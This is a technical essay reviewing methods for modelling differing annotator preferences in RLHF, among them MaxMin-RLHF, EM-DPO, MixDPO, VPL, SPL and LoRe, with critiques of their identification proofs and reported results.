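A latent class reward model fits a separate reward to each of a few unobserved groups of annotators. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first asked how badly a single reward can serve a minority, then combined a latent class reward model with a rule for training one language model to serve every group.

### What one reward costs a minority

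Suppose rewards are linear in the features of a response, and no feature vector is longer than $D$. Let $b$ be the coefficients of the shared reward, $\beta_c$ those of group $c$, and $s_c$ the group's share of the population. Chakraborty and colleagues' bound is

$$\|b-\beta_c\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-s_c)}{4D}.$$

With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the gap between their probabilities of choosing the same response. With more groups, it is the gap between group $c$ and a reference group, minus the largest gap between the reference group and any remaining group. The bound rises as group $c$ gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual. Pooling averages the groups' choice probabilities, so the average is $(1-s_c)\epsilon$ away from group $c$'s probability. Because a given change in coefficients can change logit probabilities only by a limited amount, the pooled coefficients must also differ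 from group $c$'s.

This argument assumes that one Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the averaged probabilities exactly, and usually none can. Suppose half the population has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half is indifferent. A then beats B 69 percent of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under a Bradley–Terry model, A would then beat C 83 percent of the time, but the true figure is 74 percent. The fitted reward can't match all three figures, so the bound, as proved, doesn't cover it. One set of coefficients still can't match two different groups. Which group loses more depends on the strength of each group's tastes as well as its size, because the standard fit gives strong tastes less weight.

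A second result bounds how much reward a group loses when the language model follows the shared reward instead of the group's own. The stated bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-s_c)$, but the proof squares the distance between the coefficients, which should give $\epsilon^2(1-s_c)^2$. For a 20 percent minority with $\epsilon=0.5$, the corrected factor is 0.16 instead of 0.4.

### Sorting annotators into groups

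To find the groups, MaxMin-RLHF alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward function gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices.
2. Refit each group's reward to the comparisons made by its members.

This is a cruder version of the EM algorithm, because an annotator who fits two groups almost equally well counts fully toward one of them. With only a few comparisons per person, as in the sign estimator's tests, many assignments are likely to be wrong. The algorithm also needs panel data, because the first step multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's choices.

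The language model's policy $\pi$, meaning its probabilities of giving each response, then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\Big[\min_c\,\mathbb E_\pi[r_c]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big],$$

where $r_c$ is group $c$'s reward and the KL term penalizes straying from the starting model $\pi_0$. In each round, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

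Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, already an old model in 2024. In their simulated data about film reviews, 80 percent of annotators wanted positive sentiment and 20 percent wanted brevity. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded text, while the max-min policy produced positive, short text.

They then used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. Three experiments each paired two opposed groups, such as people who wanted answers a schoolchild could follow and people who wanted answers only a PhD student could. The training data had 30 simulated users from each group, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly by its fourth iteration. GPT-4 also judged the trained models' answers to 50 test prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The win rates, in percent, were:

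| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Thorough | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The 10:1 row shows that training on a single reward can leave a minority worse off than no training. But the max-min model was trained on evenly split groups, so it should be compared with the 1:1 row. Its advantage there ranges from 0.8 to 8 points, and with only 50 prompts the smaller differences are weak evidence. The groups also follow opposite written instructions, which makes them about as easy to separate as groups can be.

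### Which group is worst off

The max-min goal compares reward levels across groups, which choices don't reveal. Suppose response A gives group 1 a reward of 3 and group 2 a reward of 1, while B gives each group 2. The worst-off group gets 1 under A and 2 under B, so the max-min policy always gives B (ignoring the KL penalty). If we subtract 2 from both of group 1's rewards, group 1 still prefers A by 1 and makes the same choices, so the model fits the data equally well. But A now gives both groups 1 and B gives group 1 a reward of 0, so the max-min policy always gives A. The reward model loss doesn't determine the constant added to each group's rewards, so arbitrary details of training may determine which group the policy protects.

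A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the policy in question, so a constant added to all of the group's rewards cancels out. In the example, response A gives group 1 a regret of 0 and group 2 a regret of 1, while response B gives them regrets of 1 and 0. Subtracting 2 from group 1's rewards doesn't change these regrets. The policy that minimizes the larger of the two groups' regrets gives each response half the time.

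The scale of regret is still a problem. If group 2's rewards were twice as large, the same rule would give A only a third of the time. The logit can't separate strong tastes from consistent answers, so minimizing the worst regret favors groups that answer consistently, whether or not they care more.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use regret in a method that needs no separate reward models. Their EM-DPO trains one language model per group. DPO treats $\lambda\log(\pi_c/\pi_0)$ as group $c$'s reward, so the probability that a member of the group picks response $y$ from a set $S$ is

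$$L_c(y)=\frac{\big(\pi_c(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'\in S}\big(\pi_c(y')/\pi_0(y')\big)^{\lambda}}.$$

The algorithm starts with several copies of the same model and uses a rough clustering of the annotators to make the copies differ. It then runs the full EM algorithm with $L_c$ as the choice probability, so annotators can belong partly to several groups, and weighted DPO replaces the weighted logit fit. The derivation assumes that the prompts people see don't depend on their group, which is reasonable if the developers assign prompts at random and less so if users write their own.

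A second stage merges the group models into one policy. Group $c$'s regret is

$$R_c(\pi)=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi_c}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_0}\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The prompt-dependent term that DPO leaves undetermined cancels here too. The aim is to minimize the largest regret, again with a KL penalty. Chidambaram and colleagues ran a lighter version, in which each round trains the policy by weighted DPO, computes the regrets, and multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's regret.

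They tested the method on simulated users who answered poll questions as people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan had, with 32 answers per training user. For each country, they scored the group model that suited it best. Accuracy averaged 73.5 percent, against 73.0 percent for a single DPO model, though the single model did better for Indonesia and Mexico. The merging stage helped more, as the largest regret among the inferred groups was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for the single model.

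### What single comparisons hide

If each person makes only one comparison, even unlimited data may not reveal the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a short example. Let half the population have taste coefficients $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. For two responses whose features differ by $x$, the first wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot x)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot x)=\tfrac12,$$

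because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$. Every pair splits 50–50 for every $\beta$, including $\beta=0$, where nobody has any preference. Comparing many different pairs doesn't help.

The example is a special case of a more general limit. Since $\sigma(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(t/2)$ and $\tanh$ is an odd function, the win probability for any mixing distribution $f$ is

$$P(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\int\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\cdot x}{2}\Big)\,\big[f(\beta)-f(-\beta)\big]\,d\beta .$$

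Single comparisons depend on $f$ only through the difference between its density at $\beta$ and at $-\beta$. A group split equally between exactly opposite tastes therefore produces the same choice probabilities as a group of indifferent people.

With linear utility, tails that aren't too heavy and enough variety in the features, this difference can be recovered. It determines the average taste, because $P(x)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14\,\mathbb E[\beta]\cdot x$ for very similar responses. In the earlier 70/30 example, an option that lowers average utility wins 51.7 percent of the time. A version with a tenth of the effect on everyone would win 48.8 percent of the time, which is below half and so correctly reflects the fall in average utility.

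The difference even determines the whole distribution if no two people have exactly opposite tastes. This would be true if, for example, everybody preferred accurate answers to inaccurate ones, however much they disagreed about length and tone. Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that two-way comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences is therefore too broad. Their argument applies when some people want the reverse of what others want on every feature that matters to them.

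### A third option or a second answer

Offering three responses instead of two solves the problem in principle. Suppose one response has a utility of +2 for half the population and −2 for the other half, and the other two responses have a utility of 0 for everyone. The first group picks the polarizing response 79 percent of the time and the second group picks it 6 percent of the time, for an average of 43 percent, compared with 33 percent if everyone were indifferent.

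Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved a general theorem about such choices. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, one choice from each of infinitely many people identifies the mixing distribution, whatever its shape, under four conditions:

- Each choice set has at least three options.
- Taste coefficients are independent of the features of the options people see.
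- The options' features vary over an open set that includes zero, so they can change a little in every direction.
- The moments $m_l=\mathbb E\|\beta\|^l$ are finite and satisfy $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$ (Carleman's condition), which stops them from growing so fast that two distributions could share them all.

Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the last condition, but the lognormal does not. The condition on features is hard to meet with text, because a reward model may have thousands of features and nobody can adjust one slightly without changing others.

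Identification also assumes unlimited data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that under Fox and colleagues' conditions the mixing distribution's quantiles are identified only "irregularly", which rules out the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate of convergence. Estimating what share of people have a taste below some value may therefore take far more data than estimating an average.

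Panel data offer another way out, because people in a divided population agree with themselves more often than indifferent people do (79 percent of the time against 50 in the earlier two-camp example). More generally, the probability that someone picks the first response in two pairs, with feature differences $x$ and $x'$, includes the term

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\Big[\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\cdot x}{2}\Big)\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\cdot x'}{2}\Big)\Big].$$

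Replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ flips both signs and leaves the product unchanged, so opposite tastes no longer cancel. Single comparisons give the odd moments of the mixing distribution, and this term gives the even ones. Two comparisons per person are therefore enough to identify the distribution, under conditions on tastes and features like those in the theorem. Learning a particular person's tastes takes much more data, at least as many varied comparisons as there are taste coefficients.

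Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option with three made-up personality types. Each type scored short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", by the personality traits they expressed. Types 1 and 2 were exact opposites and each made up 30 percent of the population, while type 3 had no opposite. Every simulated user made one choice. The accuracies below are for the group model that best suited each type:

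| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| DPO given each user's true type | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Adding a third option helped types 1 and 2, which have opposed preferences, but not type 3, roughly as the formula for $P(x)$ predicts. With two options, the preferences of types 1 and 2 cancel, so only those of type 3 show up in the data. A single DPO model learns these better than either version of EM-DPO. Even with three options, EM-DPO recovered only part of the accuracy that knowing the true types would have given. Some of the gain from the third option may also come from the fact that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

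### Groups without annotator records

Most public preference datasets contain only pairs and don't record who judged them. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a latent class model to such data by letting the group shares depend on the prompt. A small network called a router uses the prompt to assign weights to several reward functions, or heads. A penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on one head. The researchers then retrain the router on a few examples that include a description of what the user wants.

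Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of flexibility removes, and that this error grows as the groups' rewards diverge. But the proof measures the error against a predictor that is given each annotator's group. A mixture that is given only the prompt lacks this information too, so in the $\pm\beta$ population it would predict 50 percent for every pair, just as a single model does. Shen and colleagues do not prove an identification result.

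In the experiments, the "groups" were standards of quality such as clarity or humor, and the heads were linear functions of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model's features. On RPR, a dataset with nine such standards, a single reward was 65.9 percent accurate. A mixture with fixed weights reached 78.4 percent, and MiCRo reached 82.2 percent with 50 described examples per standard. When the researchers instead trained the heads on about 700,000 ordinary comparisons, MiCRo scored 81.1 percent and a single reward 80.0 percent. Most of the first gain over a single reward probably came from the training data, which was built to contain conflicting standards and left out pairs on which every standard agreed.

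*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a ranking as a series of logit choices, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on (the Plackett–Luce model). It adapts an earlier theorem to show that $k$ groups are not identified from rankings of $m$ responses if $m\le 2k-1$. The proof considers $2k$ groups that each treat all responses but one as equally good. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of the exceptional response, which gives $m$ distinct equations for $2k$ unknown shares. Because there are more unknowns than equations, two different mixtures can produce the same ranking probabilities.

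MoPLEx's theorem requires four responses for two groups, whereas Fox and colleagues show that three are enough for any number of groups. The requirements differ because MoPLEx's theorem uses one fixed set of responses and lets each group score them freely. Fox and colleagues assume that the same taste coefficients apply to many choice sets with varying features, so each set adds information about the others. The MoPLEx result is also a worst case, since it shows that some mixtures are indistinguishable but not how many.

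Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them all last. They prove that adding at least $k$ responses restores identification if the new responses have distinct scores. However, the theorem applies to data in which any response, including a new one, could be ranked first. In the training data the new responses never are, because no annotator ranks them. Two populations that rank the original responses identically still produce identical data after this step, so adding responses doesn't help distinguish them.

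MoPLEx nevertheless did well in tests on UltraFeedback, using rankings of four responses by four criteria. It matched 70.9 percent of rankings to the right criterion, while MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO and MiCRo all scored about 27 percent, barely better than guessing. It also ordered 75.0 percent of response pairs correctly, compared with 57.7 to 60.6 percent for the other three. It scored 70.7 percent without the generated responses and 71.6 percent with pairwise comparisons in place of the ranking model, so neither component explains most of the advantage. The size of the gap may partly reflect how well each method trained on a small model with 3,612 rankings.

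## Reward models with continuously varying preferences

A latent class model gives everyone in a group the same tastes. Mixed logit can also let tastes vary continuously, which suits a population without sharply separated groups. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) cites mixed logit as the basis of its method but lets only one number vary.

### Varying the strength of preference

Let $\Delta$ be the winning response's value of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ minus the losing response's. DPO gives the winner probability $\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$, with the same constant $\lambda$ for every comparison. MixDPO treats $\lambda$ as random, with distribution $p$, and minimizes

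$$-\mathbb E\Big[\log \mathbb E_{\lambda\sim p}\,\sigma(\lambda\Delta)\Big].$$

Training fits the parameters of $p$ along with the language model. Choices follow the reward difference closely when $\lambda$ is large and are almost 50/50 when it is near zero.

The log-normal version sets $\lambda=\exp(m+s\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, and averages the logit probability over 16 draws per update. This is simulated maximum likelihood with few draws. The log of a simulated average is a biased estimate of the log probability, and its gradient is biased too, although Imai and colleagues call the gradients unbiased.

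The gamma version needs no draws. For positive $\Delta$, $\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$ equals the sum of $(-1)^i e^{-i\lambda\Delta}$ over $i=0,1,2,\dots$, and each term has a simple average under a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and rate $\rho$. The result is

$$\mathbb E[\sigma(\lambda\Delta)]=1+\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(-1)^i\Big(\frac{\rho}{\rho+i\Delta}\Big)^{k}.$$

For negative $\Delta$, the probability is one minus the value at $-\Delta$. The software evaluates the sum using special functions, which it approximates with 1,000 terms. The log-normal version took about 2 percent longer to train than DPO, and the gamma version took 10 percent longer.

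MixDPO is much narrower than the mixed logits used in econometrics. Because $\lambda$ is always positive, everyone prefers the response with the higher reward, and people can differ only in how strongly they prefer it. The model therefore cannot represent one reader who likes long answers and another who likes short ones.

MixDPO also draws a new $\lambda$ for every comparison, even when the same annotator made several, so it amounts to a single shared reward with a new curve, $g(\Delta)=\mathbb E[\sigma(\lambda\Delta)]$, linking reward differences to choice probabilities. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half. The higher-reward response is then chosen 75 percent of the time at $\Delta=1$ and 94 percent at $\Delta=4$. An ordinary logit that also gave 75 percent at $\Delta=1$ would predict 99 percent at $\Delta=4$. At large reward differences, the averaged curve gives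 a higher probability to the lower-reward response being chosen, and training keeps widening those differences.

Imai and colleagues tested this on three datasets. PRISM has about 1,500 annotators and many prompts about values or controversies, Community Alignment has about 3,200 annotators from several cultures, and Anthropic HH has about 115 annotators judging helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised model from which training started. The win rates for Pythia-2.8B, in percent, were:

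| Dataset | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| Community Alignment | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Anthropic HH | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |

The gains are largest on the two datasets with more varied annotators, although on Community Alignment all three methods still lost to the starting model more often than they beat it. The HH results contradict the paper's claim that the method does not reduce aggregate performance, at least for the gamma version, which lost 11 points there and 17 with Llama-3.2-1B.

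The size of the PRISM gain is also uncertain. In a fuller set of results in the paper's appendix, DPO scored 58.7 percent and gamma 64.0, a gain of 5.3 points instead of 11.2. In the same results, a log-normal distribution scored 63.5 percent with fixed parameters and 61.0 with learned ones, so the benefit may come from the shape of the curve rather than from learning how much people vary.

Imai and colleagues also propose the learned variance of $\lambda$ as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. This variance was generally highest on Community Alignment and lowest on HH. But it depends on the scale of $\lambda$, since doubling every $\lambda$ and halving every $\Delta$ quadruples the variance without changing any choice probabilities. In the gamma runs, HH had a lower mean $\lambda$ as well as a lower variance, so the difference in variance may partly reflect a difference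 in scale. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would avoid this problem.

### A latent vector for each person

To capture people who want different things, a model needs more than one random number and a record of who made each comparison. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use both. Variational preference learning (VPL) represents a person's tastes by a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly, and makes the reward $r(q,y,z)$ depend on it. Each training step works as follows:

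1. An encoder network takes several comparisons by person $n$ and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $h_n(z)$, which describes the vectors that person is likely to have.
2. The software draws a $z$ from $h_n$.
3. The reward model uses that $z$ to score the responses in the person's comparisons, and the logit formula turns the scores into choice probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together.

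In mixed logit terms, the prior distribution $f(z)$ is the mixing distribution, the data are a panel, and the ideal objective is the panel likelihood $P_n$. Its integral is hard to compute when $z$ is long, so VPL maximizes a lower bound:

$$\log P_n\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{z\sim h_n}\Big[\sum_t\log L_{nt}(z)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(h_n\,\|\,f).$$

The first term rises as the model predicts the person's choices better. The second penalizes moving $h_n$ away from the population distribution. The two sides are equal when $h_n$ is the distribution of $z$ given the person's choices.

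The encoder's output is a continuous counterpart of the class membership probabilities $h_{nc}$ in the EM algorithm. The same network computes it for everyone, so it can encode a new person's comparisons without further training. Because the reward can be a nonlinear function of $z$, even a normal $f$ can represent a population divided into groups with different preferences.

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of $z$, which made it hard to train one policy to serve everyone. They attribute this to comparisons containing no information about scale, which is true only if users never choose against their preferences. In that case, larger rewards always fit better and nothing fixes the scale. The remedy replaces an option's reward with its average chance of beating $M$ sampled options:

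$$\tilde r(a,z)=\frac1M\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big).$$

This is a Borda count for one person. It keeps that person's ranking and puts everyone's rewards between 0 and 1, but it compresses large differences in intensity.

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated robots whose users wanted different things, such as a bowl in one of five places. In a maze with two possible goals, policies trained on a single reward settled on a wrong goal, while VPL's policies reached either goal, depending on the user. VPL also outperformed the single reward in a bowl-placing test with 100 users. VPL can choose the questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about $z$. According to the appendix, about two such questions worked as well as about eight random ones, though according to the main text, VPL only halved the number of questions needed.

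The language experiments used GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. In the Pets dataset, two types of user agreed that birds were best and rabbits worst but disagreed about cats and dogs. When comparing cats with dogs, VPL was 100 percent accurate and a single reward was 63 percent accurate. In UF-P-2, one type of user wanted helpful responses and the other wanted honest ones. With Llama-2, VPL scored 76.4 percent and a single reward 47.2 percent. On UF-P-4, which had four types of user, VPL scored 61.5 percent with GPT-2 and a single reward 53.5 percent.

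UF-P-2 was an easy test of personalization. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two user types agreed, so a single reward could do no better than chance, and any one correctly recorded answer revealed a user's type. In the Llama-2 version, the answers given to the encoder came from a pool of only 16 comparisons. The weight on the KL penalty was zero for the UF-P datasets, so the prior did not constrain the encoder, and the model learned to summarize a person's answers without fitting a mixing distribution.

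### When the latent vector goes unused

A VPL model can also undergo posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces the same distribution for everyone. The latent vector $z$ then carries no information about the person, and the model behaves like a single shared reward. If that distribution equals the prior, the KL penalty is zero, so training tends to stay at this solution when the reward model predicts nearly as well without $z$.

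Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this collapse when they trained VPL with Llama-3 models. They counted active units, the components of $z$ whose estimated means vary appreciably between people. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either of two model sizes or any of three KL weights. On UF-P-2, VPL collapsed at the smallest weight but not at one ten times larger, so too strong a KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy choices, the difficulty of compressing text into a vector, and a reward model powerful enough to do without that vector.

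Their diagnostic test reverses all of a person's choices and encodes them again. The output barely changes in a collapsed model, but in a working model trained on Pets, the mean of $z$ changed sign and the variance stayed about the same. With linear utility, someone with tastes $-\beta$ is exactly as likely to make the reversed choices as someone with tastes $\beta$ is to make the original ones. If the mixing distribution is also symmetric around zero, the distribution of tastes given the reversed choices is a mirror image of the distribution given the original choices, with the opposite mean and the same variance.

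Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) uses this pattern to train the encoder. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance for the original choices, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the reversed ones, SPL adds the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ is a constant. The loss is lowest when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. SPL also passes $z$ through two further transformations, so that its distribution need not be normal:

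$$z_k=m_k(z_{k-1},c_d)+s_k(z_{k-1},c_s)\odot z_{k-1}.$$

Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors component by component. The encoder also outputs a summary $c$ of the person's choices and a summary $c'$ of the reversed choices. Half their difference, $c_d$, changes sign when the choices reverse, while half their sum, $c_s$, stays the same. SPL uses $z$ to rescale and shift the features of each response, so the reward model can rely on $z$ more for some people than for others.

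The accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Method | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| SPL | 100.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

SPL's gain over VPL was about 25 points on Pets, 5 on UF-P-4 and 1 on UF-P-2. On UF-P-2, 91 percent of VPL's units were active in this comparison, but it still did no better than a single reward, so avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful personalization. The single reward's 62.6 percent on UF-P-2 is far above the 47.2 percent that Poddar and colleagues reported, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

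The extra loss mattered less than SPL's name suggests. On UF-P-4, the transformations alone raised accuracy to 59.1 percent, and adding the loss raised it to 62.1 percent. But the transformations and the rescaling also reached 62.1 percent without the loss. The transformations use reversed choices too, through $c_d$ and $c_s$. The mirror pattern is also only approximate when people have tastes in common. If everyone prefers accurate answers, reversing someone's choices describes a person who prefers inaccurate ones, and nobody in the population does. In a test on UF-P-4 with a smaller model and only two to four comparisons per person, SPL scored 58.1 percent, while VPL and a single reward both scored 56.9 percent.

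### Tests on real people

All of these users were simulated. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested VPL on comparisons by real users from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers kept only prompts that seemed to invite personal taste, pairs on which five language model judges disagreed, and people with at least five comparisons. The test set had 89 people from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM.

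Their comparison included Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a 2023 method in which a small network takes a person's earlier comparisons as input and directly predicts later choices. It also included a language model prompted to judge which response a person would prefer, with and without SynthesizeMe, their method for adding personal information to the prompt. The accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

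| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without personal information | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| Single Bradley–Terry reward | 68.3 | 64.3 |

VPL did better than GPO and the prompted judges on PRISM, but a single reward model that ignored who the person was did better than VPL on both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The single model had much more training data because it could also use comparisons from people who had made too few for personalization. After filtering, only 23 people from Chatbot Arena remained for training the personalized models, which is very few for learning how tastes vary across a population. The results show that discarding data in order to personalize can hurt performance, but they don't show how VPL would do with equal data.

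### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Low-rank reward modeling (LoRe), which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the encoder with a simpler structure. It learns $K$ shared reward functions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ and gives each person a weight on each:

$$r_n(q,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{nk}\,v_k(q,y).$$

LoRe uses the linear utility of a standard mixed logit, with learned reward functions as the features and each person's weights as the taste coefficients. It estimates these weights directly instead of fitting a mixing distribution. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, so each person's reward function is a weighted average of the shared ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops this restriction so that one person can dislike what another likes.

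For a new person, the shared rewards stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. Freedman does this by minimizing

$$-\sum_t\log\sigma\big(w\cdot(v_t^{w}-v_t^{l})\big)+0.5\,\|w\|^2,$$

where $v_t^{w}$ and $v_t^{l}$ list the shared rewards of the winning and losing responses in comparison $t$. The penalty is equivalent to assuming that weights have a standard normal distribution in the population and choosing the most probable weights given the person's choices. A normal mixing distribution therefore returns when data are scarce.

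Freedman tested this step on simulated people, using 20 comparisons per person. Their views were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and the six shared reward functions were hand-made scores for moral concerns such as care and authority. The fitted weights ordered 86 to 91 percent of response pairs the same way as the true weights, depending on the century. So 20 comparisons can be enough to estimate six weights when the features are correct, but the experiment didn't test whether learned reward functions would suit new people. Freedman also cites a related method, by Shenfeld and colleagues, that needed as few as ten comparisons.

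These personal rewards then rank a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking, so the vote doesn't require comparing reward scales between people, but it also ignores how strongly anyone feels. The winner can depend on the voting rule. When jurors came from all three centuries, the four rules tested agreed on the winner for only one question in three.

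### Adapting through the prompt

SynthesizeMe puts information about the new person in the judge's prompt and doesn't change the judge's parameters. A language model first guesses which response the person preferred in each of several comparisons and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses and uses some of the person's other comparisons to select the most helpful set of explanations. The model then writes a short description of the person, and the method selects past comparisons to include with it in the prompt. The method has no explicit mixing distribution, so any assumptions about how tastes vary come from the language model's earlier training.

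Five comparisons from a new person were enough for Llama-3.3-70B to judge more accurately on Chatbot Arena than it did without personal information. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional comparison from 2 to 15. Overall accuracy was 62.0 percent, compared with 56.7 percent without personal information.

The past comparisons seem to matter more than the descriptions. Comparisons alone also scored 62.0 percent, while descriptions alone scored 53.7 percent, which is lower than the score with no personal information. On PRISM, comparisons alone scored 57.8 percent, the full method 57.0 percent, and the judge without personal information 54.4 percent.

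The benefit was smaller or absent with stronger models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, SynthesizeMe lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68.1 to 66.4 percent and raised it on PRISM from 56.5 to 57.8 percent, in one run each. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training may have included the public Chatbot Arena data, which would give the judge without personal information an unusual advantage on that benchmark.
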